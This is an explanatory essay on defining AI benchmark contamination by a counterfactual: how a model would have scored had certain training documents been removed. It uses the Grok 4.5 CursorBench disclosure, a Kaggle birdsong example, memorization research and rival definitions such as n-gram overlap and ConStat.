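# Defining benchmark contamination by what a model could do without particular training documents

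## What it means to ask how a model would score without a document

Benchmark contamination is a problem in measuring AI systems. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them, and developers use benchmark scores to compare models. Developers also train their models on huge amounts of text, some of which may contain the answers. A model can then score well on tasks whose solutions were in its training data and do much worse on a task that nobody has solved in public. Researchers disagree over what should count as contamination. One proposed definition counts a success as contaminated if the model would not have succeeded had particular documents been left out of its training data.

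Grok 4.5, a language model that SpaceXAI released on 8 July 2026, is a concrete example. SpaceXAI trained it jointly with Cursor, a maker of AI coding software that it had acquired. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI pitched the model more as a coding and work tool than as a consumer chatbot. In its launch post, *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor left the model's result on its own benchmark, CursorBench, off the chart. Cursor explained in a footnote that an earlier snapshot of its codebase had been accidentally included in the training data, which gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on the benchmark. It wrote that the "exact impact is unclear" and that it had removed the data for future models.

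On its public leaderboard for version 3.2 of the benchmark, Cursor listed Grok 4.5 with an asterisk, at 66.7% for high reasoning effort, 65.4% for medium and 63.5% for low. At high effort, it tied with Anthropic's Opus 5 but cost $1.51 a task, compared with $3.91 for Opus 5. Nobody has published the score that Grok 4.5 would have reached if the snapshot had never been in its training data.

The other scores on the leaderboard do not show what Grok 4.5 would have scored without the snapshot. Composer 2.5, Cursor's previous model, scored 56.1%, more than ten points lower, but Grok 4.5 belongs to a different size class and had a broader mix of training data, so some unknown part of that gap is ordinary improvement. Scores for later models don't help either, because the tasks have changed. On version 4.1, Cursor lists Grok 4.6 and 4.7 but no longer lists 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which appears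 on both lists, went from 67.2% on the old tasks to 40.9% on the new ones at its maximum setting. The direct way to find out would be to train Grok 4.5 again without the snapshot and give both models the same test. SpaceXAI trained the original on tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 chips, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, and a company is unlikely to repeat a run of that size to settle a question about one benchmark score.

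CursorBench was supposed to be safe from this. Its tasks come from the daily work of Cursor's engineers. According to Sasha Rush, a researcher at the company, engineers record the questions they put to the model and the code changes they then submit as answers (relayed in the commentary *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026)). The code is private, so a crawl of the public web should not pick it up. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (March 2026) described the benchmark as "completely avoiding train-set contamination". Four months later the company disclosed the accident. Keeping a test off the web protects it from other people's crawlers, but a developer that holds both the test and the training data can still accidentally train on the test.

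### How a document gets into a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, used to predict what comes next in a text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first and usually longest phase of training, developers run text through the model and adjust the parameters to make each token that actually came next slightly more probable. A modern model is trained on trillions of tokens.

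Training on a document slightly changes a model's parameters, and that change is mixed with the changes from all the other documents. Sometimes the model can reproduce a passage from the document word for word. More often no such trace is visible, though the document may still have made some answers slightly more likely. Because the changes are mixed together, nobody can remove a document from a trained model the way one deletes a file, so it is hard to work out after training how the model would score without it.

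Developers then train the model further. To build Composer 2, an earlier model, Cursor took an existing model with about a trillion parameters, continued its pretraining on mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning. In that phase, the model makes several attempts at a problem, a scoring procedure rates them, and the developers adjust the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Test answers can get into training at any of these stages. For Grok 4.5, Cursor disclosed only that the snapshot was in "training".

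The collection of text that a developer trains on is its corpus, and most developers keep theirs private. As the beginner's guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) points out, even a company that lets anyone download a model's parameters usually does not release the data behind them. The exceptions give a fair idea of what goes in:

- Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* sets out the recipe for a small open model trained on 11.2 trillion tokens. In the first and largest stage, 85% of the text came from the web, 12% was code and 3% was mathematics. The code portion explicitly includes notebooks from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. (A notebook is a document that interleaves code, its output and commentary.)
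- The developers of another open model, in *daVinci-LLM* (2026), crawled public repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub and kept those that at least ten users had starred. A filter like that favours code people found useful, and a winning solution to a well-known contest is a good candidate.
- The Stack v3, a dataset that Hugging Face built for training language models, holds code and notebooks from 173 million GitHub repositories, as *Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports.

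None of these developers set out to collect test answers. The answers get into training data because benchmark makers often use problems that someone has already solved in public, since writing hard problems with reliable solutions from scratch is slow and expensive. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of coding ability, consists of old bugs in open-source projects. The projects' histories contain the fixes, and developers commonly train models on those projects. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark and reported in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that every leading model it tested could, for certain tasks, reproduce either the original human-written fix or details of the problem text word for word.

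### Why research benchmarks are especially exposed

Some benchmarks measure whether AI systems can do machine learning research and engineering themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework that calls for monitoring how well models can do this work, since a model that does it well could speed up the development of further models. An inflated score would make a model look closer to having that ability than it is.

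*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) is one such test, built from 75 old Kaggle competitions. In each, an AI agent (a language model with tools for writing and running code) receives the contest's description and data and has up to 24 hours to hand in a file of predictions. A grading program scores the file and looks up where it would have placed among the people who originally competed. Medals follow Kaggle's rules. In a contest with a thousand or more teams, a place in the top 10% earns bronze and the top 5% earns silver.

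The other common format is replication. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent one of 20 papers from a leading 2024 machine learning conference and requires it to write all the code and reproduce the results from scratch. Its grading scheme breaks the 20 papers into 8,316 separate requirements.

Both formats rely on published work for grading, either a contest's human leaderboard or a paper's results. But the people who did that work tend to share their methods. Kaggle winners post their notebooks and describe their approach in the site's forums, and the original code for almost all of the PaperBench papers is online.

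Both benchmarks forbid agents to look up the answers. PaperBench (Starace et al.) lets agents browse the web but bars them from using the original code for each paper or any known replications. MLE-bench (Chan et al.) forbids agents to view solutions online, and it disqualifies code that is more than 60% similar to any of the 50 top notebooks for the competition. These rules govern what an agent does during the test, but they don't control what was in the model's training corpus, as both papers acknowledge. MLE-bench warns that models may have "memorized answers or intuitions about the solutions". The papers that PaperBench asks agents to replicate are now more than two years old, but they were recent enough in early 2025 that Starace and colleagues thought the models of that time were probably unaffected, though they worried about later ones.

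### One competition, one notebook

In an invented example, 1,200 teams entered a Kaggle competition some years ago to identify birds from sound recordings. The organisers supplied 3,000 recordings labelled with the right species and another 20,000 without labels. Most teams trained a classifier on the 3,000 and ignored the rest. The winner trained a first classifier on the labelled recordings, used it to guess the species in the unlabelled ones, kept only the guesses to which it gave a probability of at least 90%, and trained a second classifier on the enlarged set. This is a real method called pseudo-labelling. Afterwards she published her notebook, with all the code and settings, and a blog post that explains the method in prose without any code.

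Later a developer trains a language model on a corpus that contains both the notebook and the post. An evaluator tests the model on the old competition. Its predictions would have placed 90th out of 1,200 and earned a bronze medal.

Would it still earn the medal without the notebook?

"Without" here means that the notebook is left out of the training data. The agent had no internet connection during the test, so in one sense it was already working without the notebook. The question is how it would score on the same test if the same developer had used the same training procedure on the same corpus, minus that one file.

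The answer will usually be a rate rather than a yes or no. Language models generate text partly at random, so an agent may win a medal on one attempt and miss it on the next. Suppose the actual model wins a medal in six attempts out of ten, and the model trained without the notebook wins in two out of ten. The removal effect is the expected score with the documents minus the expected score without them, which here is four medals in every ten attempts. It cannot be used to identify which of the six medals the model won because of the notebook.

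If the blog post stays in the corpus, the second model may learn the trick from it and win medals just as often, so the notebook will seem to have made no difference. If the post is removed too, the model may no longer win those medals. The result depends on which documents we imagine removing (the target documents), so anyone who asks the question has to name them.

### Answer, method and skill

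The model in the example could have earned its medal in quite different ways.

The agent might have reproduced the winner's published code almost exactly, including the 90% cut-off. A similarity check has a reasonable chance of catching this. If the notebook were removed from the training data, and there were no other copies, the agent could no longer win the medal this way.

The agent might instead have used a method it learned from the notebook. It writes fresh code, but it labels the unlabelled recordings with a first classifier because it learned from the notebook, during training, to use that method on this type of problem. The code doesn't resemble the winner's, so a plagiarism detector doesn't flag it. Chan and colleagues concede that reuse of high-level strategies is hard to detect. Here too, the medal may depend entirely on the notebook. But the method is also useful in other contests,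 such as ones about whale calls or medical scans, and a person who picked it up by studying old notebooks would get credit for having learned something.

The remaining possibility is that the model relied on general skill. Thousands of documents cover how to load audio files, train a classifier, test it on held-out recordings and fix whatever breaks, so removing one of them would change almost nothing. If those skills were enough for a place in the top 120, the model would still have won its medal had the winning notebook been left out of the corpus.

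Asking how a model would score without a document therefore separates general skill fairly well from what the model got from that document. It separates recalled answers from learned methods much less well, since removing the notebook can remove either. One of the main disputes is whether both should count as contamination.

The same ambiguity applies to Grok 4.5. One CursorBench task in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* starts from an engineer's complaint that a job reports failure even after a later attempt has succeeded. The real cause is a fault in a tool that translates the code before it runs. If the snapshot dates from after the engineer's repair, it could have contained the repair. An earlier snapshot could still have made the model familiar with the surrounding code, such as where the retry logic is, what names the team uses, and which files depend on which. Cursor gave no date for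 the snapshot in its launch post or on the leaderboard.

A model that has already learned Cursor's codebase is a better tool for Cursor's own engineers, and 66.7% may fairly reflect the performance they would get. A customer with a different codebase gets little benefit from that training, so the score that matters to them is the one the model would get if it hadn't been trained on the snapshot.

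## The case for defining contamination by removal

Long before anyone trained a language model, statisticians measured the importance of a piece of data by leaving it out. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace the method to a 1982 book by Cook and Weisberg on linear regression. The version researchers now use for neural networks comes from work on image classifiers, programs that label pictures.

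Image classifiers often label 95% to 100% of their training pictures correctly but only 50% to 80% of new ones. The gap suggests that they memorize many training labels, but a correct answer doesn't show which. A classifier may get a training picture right because it stored the label, or because it saw thousands of similar pictures. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, separated the two by asking how often the classifier would still be right if training had gone ahead without that one picture:

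mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, training on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, training on S without example i]

Here S is the training set, xᵢ is one of its pictures and yᵢ is that picture's label. A is the training procedure and h is the classifier it produces. The formula uses probabilities because training is partly random. For example, the parameters start at random values, so two runs on the same data produce different classifiers. If 95 in 100 classifiers label a picture of an odd-looking bobsled correctly after training on it, and 15 in 100 do so without it, the picture's score is 0.80. For an ordinary bobsled, the two rates might be 98 and 96 in 100, giving a score of 0.02.

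Feldman counts a label as memorized when its score exceeds a fixed constant "such as 0.5". The average score over a training set equals, in expectation, the generalization gap, which is the difference between a model's accuracy on its training data and its accuracy on new data.

Feldman's main argument is that when many kinds of example are rare, a model has to memorize some labels to come close to the best possible accuracy on new data, so he did not treat memorization as a fault. The formula measures how much a success depends on one example, but not whether that dependence is objectionable.

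Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, then measured how a training picture affects accuracy on a test picture. They used the same formula, except that the classifier now had to label the test picture. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they found 1,641 pairs in which the training picture considerably improved accuracy on the test picture. Across the collections they studied, when the improvement exceeded 0.4, the two pictures were almost always near duplicates or part of the same series of photos. The method found what most people would call contamination without comparing the pictures themselves.

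They also measured how much such training pictures raised accuracy on a whole benchmark. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures, they trained networks with and without the training pictures that had strongly affected a test picture, and repeated this 100 times. Without those pictures, average accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 affected test pictures it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for almost all of the overall loss.

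### Counterfactual memorization

A language model has text to predict instead of a label to get right. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted Feldman's formula to this case:

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x), where S contains x] − E[M(A(S′), x), where S′ does not contain x]

- x is the document in question.
- S and S′ are random subsets of the full collection of documents, D.
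- A is the training procedure, so A(S) is the model that results from training on S.
- M(A(S), x) is that model's performance on x. Zhang and colleagues gave the model the document up to each point, took its most likely next token, and counted the share of tokens it got right.
- E is the expected value, meaning the average over the random choice of subsets and over the randomness of training.

If models trained on a news story predict 50% of its tokens correctly, and models not trained on it predict 25%, the story's score is 0.25.

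In Feldman's formula, the two training sets differ by exactly one example. Here the other documents vary too, and averaging over many subsets evens out their effect. Estimating the score this way takes much less computation, because researchers train one batch of models on random subsets instead of training a new model for each document. For any document, they split the batch into models trained with it and models trained without it, and subtract one group's average from the other's.

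Zhang and colleagues did this for news articles, web pages and Wikipedia. For each collection, they took about 2.1 million documents and trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters. Each model made 60 passes over a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models had trained on any given document and about 300 had not.

The printed examples from the news collection have scores from about 0.036 to 0.65. A notice in capital letters about employment discrimination scored 0.65, a soup recipe scored 0.58, and a report about a Texas student's suspension scored 0.28. Automatically written notices about stock options scored lowest. In the collection as a whole, 85% of documents never scored above 0.2 during training. On average the models predicted 47.6% of tokens in their training articles and 31.1% in new ones, so by Feldman's identity the average score must have been about 0.165.

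Low scores have two different causes. The stock notices all follow one template, so models that never saw a particular notice still predicted it well because they had seen many like it. Models predicted garbled pages and text in languages that are rare in the collection badly, even after training on them 60 times. The highest scores went to documents of middling difficulty, which a model can predict well only after training on them.

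Removing a competition's winning notebook from a model's training data should make no difference to its score if the competition is so easy that the model doesn't need the notebook, or so hard that the model can't use it. A removal effect of zero therefore means little unless we know the model's scores with and without the notebook.

### From a document to a benchmark task

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much one training document affects a model's predictions of another document. Among the news examples they print, the largest effect was 0.38, for an article that was in both the training and test sets because the crawler had saved it under two versions of its URL. The effect was 0.12 for an agency story that appeared on two websites and 0.07 for two differently worded reports of the same hockey game.

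Two more changes turn this into a definition of benchmark contamination. A set of target documents, T, takes the place of the single document, and the score on a benchmark task, b, takes the place of accuracy on a text:

removal effect(T, b) = E[score of A(D) on b] − E[score of A(D without T) on b]

The averages now cover randomness in both training and the model's attempts at the task. In the birdsong example, where T is the winner's notebook and the score is the medal rate, the difference is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40, so two thirds of the model's medals depended on the notebook.

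If a benchmark has several tasks, we average across them. Suppose the benchmark has two more competitions, one easy and one very hard, and the target documents are the winning notebooks for all three.

| Competition | Medal rate with the notebooks | Medal rate without them | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birdsong | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Easy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Very hard | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
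| Average | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.13 |

All three notebooks were in the training data, but only one of them affected the score.

Recent work on benchmarks frames contamination this way. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026), a paper on correcting for contamination, describes inflation as the amount by which a contaminated model's score exceeds that of an ideal clean model. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, calls contamination "an intervention with a measurable causal effect" and uses an experiment to measure that effect directly.

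For that experiment Singh invented 2,048 small programming tasks. Each has a gap that the model fills by choosing one of four values, and the right value can be found only in a private fact linked to the task by a code. Singh then trained pairs of adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters attached to an existing model. One adapter in each pair learned the facts for half of the tasks and the other learned the facts for the other half, so only one of the two had seen the answer to any given task.

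Models that had not seen the answer chose correctly about 25% of the time, as expected from guessing among four options. Seeing the answer raised accuracy by 3.22 to 10.66 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. These gains are modest, given that each training record with an answer appeared 32 times. They also come from a short round of extra training, so they don't measure the effect of a single web page in pretraining.

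### What the definition leaves open

For the birdsong medal, the target documents T could be the notebook alone, the notebook and the blog post, every page that discusses the competition, or everything on Kaggle about audio. *When Benchmarks Leak* treats three kinds of material as contaminating: exact copies of test items, items with the same meaning, and items from the same source as the test, such as the other half of a randomly split benchmark. Removing same-source items takes away ordinary practice material. A model that had never seen a Kaggle competition would probably do worse at this one, but few people would call the other competitions contamination.

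We also cannot test the documents one at a time and add up the results. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that the combined effect of related examples is often much larger than the sum of their separate effects, and Zhang and colleagues found that documents with many near copies tend to have low scores.

*TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that most measures of memorization test whether a model assigns a text a higher probability than a reference does, so what counts as memorization depends on the reference. If the reference guesses at random, everything the model has learned counts. If the reference is a general language model, grammar and common knowledge no longer count. If the reference was trained in the same way on different records from the same source, skill at the task no longer counts either, and what remains is mostly what the model learned from its particular records.

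Removing text also makes the training set smaller, which can lower a score by itself. To account for this, Feldman and Zhang compared removing memorized images with removing the same number of random ones. On ImageNet, removing the most memorized 32% lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing a random 32% lowered it by about 2.6, so most of the loss came from the smaller training set. One notebook among trillions of tokens is too small for this to matter. It would matter if T were all of Kaggle, and a fair comparison would then replace T with other text of similar length and quality.

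The formula also averages over many training runs, but people usually want to know about one model, and Grok 4.5 came from a single run. Another run on the same data, with different random numbers, might have scored a little higher or lower on CursorBench and might have learned more or less from the snapshot. Nobody can repeat the original run exactly with one file missing, because removing a file changes the order of everything after it. The practical comparison is between the model's actual score and the average score of models trained without the target documents.

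Finally, the proposed definition counts a success as contaminated if it would "vanish", but removing documents rarely brings a medal rate down to zero. Feldman suggested a cut-off of 0.5. Feldman and Zhang used 0.25 for a picture's effect on itself and 0.15 for its effect on a test picture. They chose 0.15 partly because two independent rounds of the experiment then picked out mostly the same pairs, which addresses noise but not how much help is too much. The birdsong medal, with an effect of 0.40, counts as contaminated at 0.15 and 0.25 but not at 0.5, even though two thirds of the medals depended on the notebook. It seems better to report the two rates and their difference, and to leave cut-offs to people who have to make a yes-or-no decision.

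### The cost of retraining

Comparing one training run with the target documents to one without them is not enough to measure the effect of removing them, because two models trained on identical data also get different scores. Zhang and colleagues note that, for a single document, this random variation is much larger than the effect they want to measure.

Suppose that the medal rate in the birdsong competition varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.10. With one run on each side, the standard error of the difference is about 0.14, so a true effect of 0.40 could easily come out as 0.26 or 0.54. More attempts by the same two models would only measure their own medal rates more precisely, so reducing this error requires more training runs. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many. With four runs on each side it is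 about 0.07, and with 16 it is about 0.035.

The number of training runs grows enormously if we test every document separately. Feldman and Zhang calculated that for 50,000 training pictures, keeping the error in each picture's estimate below 0.1 would take millions of runs. They instead trained each model on a random 70% of the pictures and used the same models to estimate the effect of every picture, which took 2,000 runs for ImageNet and 4,000 for each of the two smaller collections. With language models, Zhang and colleagues found that the ranking of documents was nearly stable with 96 models. With 192, its correlation with the ranking from all 400 was at least 0.99.

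Ustaomeroglu and colleagues need only two models. They split the data for fine-tuning (extra training on a smaller, specialised set) into random halves and train one model on each, so each record is used to fine-tune only one of the models. The difference between the two models on a record, averaged over many random splits, equals counterfactual memorization for models trained on half the data. They acknowledge that a single pair gives a noisy estimate for any one record.

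Sharing models helps less with a disputed benchmark score. There is only one set of target documents, so a few runs with the documents and a few without might be enough, but each is a full-scale training run.

Researchers therefore use smaller models as stand-ins, and the evidence on these is mixed. Feldman and Zhang compared four standard designs of image network and found that they memorized much the same pictures when their overall accuracy was similar. They also tried a faster method, in which they trained one network fully and then retrained only its last layer on each random subset of the pictures. This cut training time by a factor of 720, and the resulting networks had good overall accuracy, but the method identified only 38 pictures as memorized, compared with 18,099 under full retraining. The fixed layers had been trained on every picture, so they still held information from the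 pictures left out of each subset. A test that repeats only the last stage of training can miss what the model learned earlier.

Model size matters too. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, studied seven models of 1.4 to 65 billion parameters and found that larger ones benefited more from contamination where they still had room to improve. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues fine-tuned much smaller models and found no consistent effect of size as long as they stopped training when performance on held-out data was best. The first study is closer to our question because it measured benchmark scores, while the second looked at private details.

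Using a small model for research benchmarks has a simpler problem. A model of 112 million parameters wins no Kaggle medals with or without the notebook, so its removal effect is zero, and researchers can't infer anything about a larger model from that. They can use small models to check whether a document makes some passage or answer more predictable, but not to measure how many points a frontier agent gained from it.

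### A measure that needs no retraining

Several groups have tried to estimate the effect of removing training documents without new training runs, for example with influence functions, which use calculus. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) instead uses only the finished model.

They split a training passage into a prefix p and the suffix s that follows it. Earlier work had often counted a passage as memorized if the model, given p, was likely to produce s. But a model that completes "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" may simply know that this is a common placeholder name. So they also measure how likely s is after other prefixes, drawn at random from the training data, and average those probabilities to get P(s). A passage counts as memorized if it passes two tests:

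P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n

The first test requires the model to have a real chance of producing the suffix, and the second requires the suffix to be much more likely after its own prefix than in general. In effect, the second test uses the same model with unrelated prompts as a substitute for a model that never saw the passage. The phrase "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski" has a ratio of 3.0 because the name is well known, while a line containing the product name "Corsair Gold AX850" has a ratio of 1,560.

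With this measure, Tiwari and colleagues found that in the largest models they examined, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that would count as memorized under the older test were just statistically common. They also checked the measure against actual removal by training small models of 124 million parameters with and without each of 50 Wikipedia passages. The results had a correlation of 0.71 with their ratio. They describe the ratio as "a ranking proxy", which seems right because it can help sort passages by how much they depend on having been in the training data, but it doesn't give the size of the effect.

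The measure also doesn't cover a large part of the benchmark problem. It applies only to a fixed string of words, and when an agent writes fresh code using the winner's method, there is no fixed string to check. Tiwari and colleagues tested it only on models straight out of pretraining, and they warn that later training could bias the estimate of P(s). The threshold n must also be set separately for each model.

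### Why put up with the cost

The main argument for the counterfactual definition is that people use a benchmark score to find out what a model can do, and the removal effect is in the same units as the score. If an evaluator reports that the medal rate would have been 0.38 instead of 0.52 without certain training documents, readers know how much to adjust the score. They can't work that out from being told that the benchmark shares text with 8% of the training documents.

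Text shared between a benchmark and the training data often doesn't raise scores much. Meta checked its Llama 3 models' training data for benchmark text, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that an estimated 52% of Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine, was contaminated, with virtually no effect on performance. For two other benchmarks, PiQA and HellaSwag, both the overlap and the estimated gain were high. Meta estimated the gains by comparing the score on the whole benchmark with the score on the clean part. This is weaker evidence than retraining would be, because the clean questions may have been easier or harder for other reasons. It still suggests that the amount of overlap is a poor guide to how much a score has gained.

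Researchers who work with overlap tend to accept this standard themselves. There are many ways to count overlap, and they flag different test items. Singh and colleagues argue that we should choose between them by checking whether the items they flag give the model an undue advantage. If that is how we judge an overlap measure, then the advantage is what we care about, and overlap is an easily computed sign of it.

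The definition also covers documents that help a model without containing matching text, such as the winner's blog post, which a search for lines from the notebook would miss. Singh's experiments offer indirect evidence that such documents can help. After training the adapters, Singh reworded the programming tasks and tested the models again. The advantage from having seen the answers was almost unchanged, at 3.21 to 10.31 points. When Singh also renamed the tables and data fields, it was still 2.80 to 5.60 points. This evidence is indirect because Singh changed the wording of the test, whereas the blog post changes the wording of the training text. Zhang and colleagues, whose models were far smaller, found strong effects mainly between documents with a lot of text in common. They expected more capable models to show strong effects between documents that share only their meaning.

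Lastly, under this definition, a model gets credit for what it could have done anyway. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) proposes a harsher correction, the Anti-Hack score, which marks every leaked test item as wrong and recalculates the result. If an evaluator treated all three competitions in the table as leaked, the model's Anti-Hack score would be zero, although it would have won medals in 90% of its attempts at the easy one without seeing the notebook. The Anti-Hack score is quick to calculate, taking minutes if the evaluator knows which items leaked. It is also a useful lower limit. As long as the leaked items didn't help the model with the rest of the test, its score without the leak should lie between the Anti-Hack score and the published one, which for the three competitions is between 0 and 0.52.

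## Rival definitions: overlap, failure on fresh tasks, and no objection to public knowledge

Most developers who check their models for contamination search the training data for text from the test; they rarely estimate a removal effect. Other researchers instead check whether the model does equally well on new tasks of the same kind. Some people who build AI research agents see little wrong with using published solutions, since human researchers routinely do the same.

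### Test text in the training data

Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, state the overlap definition in one line. If D is the training data and B is the benchmark, contamination occurs when

D ∩ B ≠ ∅

The survey defines contamination as the training data and the test set having at least one item in common. It separates cases where only the question was in the training data from cases where the answer was there too, but counts both as contamination.

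Applying the definition requires a rule for when two texts match. The best-known rule comes from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) searched the training data for 13-grams (runs of 13 consecutive words) from their benchmarks. They cut out each match along with some of the surrounding text, and if that left a document in more than ten pieces, they discarded the whole document. They ignored any 13-gram that matched more than ten training documents, since most of those were stock phrases and legal boilerplate.

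A bug left some overlap between GPT-3's training data and the benchmarks, and retraining the model would have cost too much, so Brown and colleagues measured the effect of the overlap afterwards. They marked a test example as "dirty" if it shared a run of words with any training document (8 to 13 words for most benchmarks) and as "clean" otherwise. They then compared the model's score on the clean examples with its score on the full benchmark.

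The check flagged 93% of the examples in DROP, a reading test. But in every match that was inspected, the training data contained only the passage, which the model gets to read during the test anyway, and not the questions or answers. Comparing scores didn't help much either. On DROP, GPT-3 scored 29.5 on the clean examples and 36.5 overall, which looks like inflation. But on QuAC, another reading test, it scored higher on the clean examples (54.1) than overall (44.3). Only 38 of QuAC's 7,353 examples were clean, and those may simply have been easier.

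LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage, had the reverse problem. The check flagged 43% of its examples, and much of the overlap seemed genuine. Yet GPT-3 scored 86.0 on the clean examples and 86.4 overall, so the copies apparently made almost no difference.

Developers still use much the same method. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes a search of all the training data for 8-grams from benchmarks. In the worst-affected dataset, 0.026% of documents matched. The report warns that the search won't find test items that have been paraphrased or translated. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, tried the 13-gram rule on training examples that restate a test problem in other words. It removed only 6.09% of them for one coding benchmark and 0.10% for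 another.

The choice of text to search also matters. *Tmax* (2026), which presents a training recipe for command-line agents, compared the task descriptions in its training data with those in two benchmarks and found no shared 13-grams. That is good evidence that the training data contained no copies of the test tasks. But a search of task descriptions would miss the birdsong winner's notebook unless she quoted the competition's description in it.

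Some researchers have widened the definition to deal with this. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, count "any leakage of information that provides a signal for the correct label" as contamination. This includes reworded answers but excludes test questions without their answers and practice on other examples of the same task. Their definition is closer to what people worry about, but searching for matching strings is no longer enough to determine whether a document qualifies.

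Anyone with the training data can apply the narrow definition without running a model, which is its great strength. A developer can search the data before training and delete any matches, whereas nobody can measure the effect of removing documents until there is a model to test. People can also use the narrow definition to decide cases that the counterfactual definition can't yet settle. By the narrow definition, the snapshot in Grok 4.5's training data is enough to call the model's CursorBench score contaminated, however many points the snapshot added.

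People then mistake the verdict for a statement about the score. Cheng and colleagues depart from their own definition later in the survey, where they describe overlap that brings no improvement as "non-contamination", although it satisfies the formula.

### A score that doesn't carry over

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) defines a model as contaminated if its benchmark score is inflated and does not generalize, "regardless of how it was achieved".

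They have several complaints about searching for copies. Finding a copy doesn't establish whether the score still predicts how the model will do in real use. Training data on the scale of the internet probably includes examples of almost any task, so it is hard to separate seen tasks from unseen ones. Outsiders usually can't search the data, and a developer who wants to cheat can train on reworded test items. A developer may also try many versions of a model and keep whichever scores best on the benchmark, which inflates the score without any test text entering the training data. This last complaint also applies to the counterfactual definition, because there is no document to remove.

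Their alternative is to compare the model's score on the benchmark, B, with its score on a similar reference benchmark, R. Since R may be harder or easier than B, they use other models to correct for difficulty. A model is contaminated by more than δ if

s(B) − H(s(R)) > δ

Here s(B) and s(R) are the model's scores on benchmarks B and R, and H converts a score on R into the expected score on B. H comes from ranking a set of reference models by their scores on each benchmark. A model that beats 70% of them on R should beat about 70% of them on B, so its expected score on B is the score at that rank.

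In the paper's illustration, two models both score 72% on B. One scores 60% on R, which predicts a score of 37% on B, so its actual score is 35 points higher than expected. The other is about 4 points above expectation, which could easily be chance. To tell inflation from chance, Dekoninck and colleagues repeat the calculation many times on random resamples of the reference models and the test questions and see how much the gap varies.

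R can be the same questions in different words, new questions in the style of the originals, or a different benchmark for the same skill. A model that has memorized the exact wording does worse on reworded questions, but one that has learned the answers may do worse only on new questions.

To test ConStat, its developers deliberately contaminated models by fine-tuning them on benchmark questions, either in the original wording or reworded. With new questions as the reference, ConStat detected 98.4% of the 61 usable models. The best of the older methods, which look for signs that a model has seen the test text, detected 70.5%, and it needed clean tuning data that nobody would have in practice. Because the developers had trained on only half of each benchmark, they could also measure the true score inflation as the gap between the two halves. ConStat's estimates matched it closely (r² = 0.94).

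Results on models whose history is unknown depend heavily on the reference. Microsoft's Phi-2 scored 36 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, than its score on another mathematics benchmark would predict. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the difference in format caused the gap, since models can write out their reasoning on GSM8K but must choose an answer immediately on the other benchmark. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, lists the need for a defensible reference as ConStat's main limitation and calls the method "statistical rather than causal".

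Reference tasks can also be too similar to the benchmark. In Singh's experiment, rewording the tasks hardly changed the advantage from having seen the answers, so comparing scores on the two versions would have revealed almost none of that advantage. Inflation can also go undetected with new questions from the same source. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on reworded test items often raised scores on the rest of the same benchmark but mostly not on related benchmarks.

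ConStat also has a limitation for old Kaggle competitions, because it measures inflation relative to reference models. If those models are contaminated too, it detects only the excess. Every leading model has probably trained on many of the same public notebooks, so they could all have inflated medal rates and still pass the test. Creating fresh competitions for comparison would also be hard, since each needs new data and, if the score is a medal rate, new human competitors.

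### Public knowledge as fair game

AIRA2 is a machine learning research agent from Meta. On 30 MLE-bench competitions, its best version reached an average percentile rank of 81.5% after 24 hours. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) name contamination as a limitation of this result and add that a longer search may just give the agent more chances to recall a winning solution.

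Hambardzumyan and colleagues then offer a "pragmatic argument" for treating all available data as "fair game". Evaluators could give agents the winning solutions and the blog posts about them and ask the agents to do better, instead of making them reproduce old results without that material. The paper suggests this as a direction for research agents, not as a definition of contamination.

I think the appeal is obvious, because research normally works this way. It also makes reciting useless. If the task is to beat the birdsong winner, an agent that reproduces her notebook only ties with her and gets no credit.

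But the argument doesn't justify the medal rates that evaluators already report. A bronze medal in the birdsong competition is based on comparing the agent with 1,200 teams. The winner published her notebook after the competition, so none of the other teams had read it.

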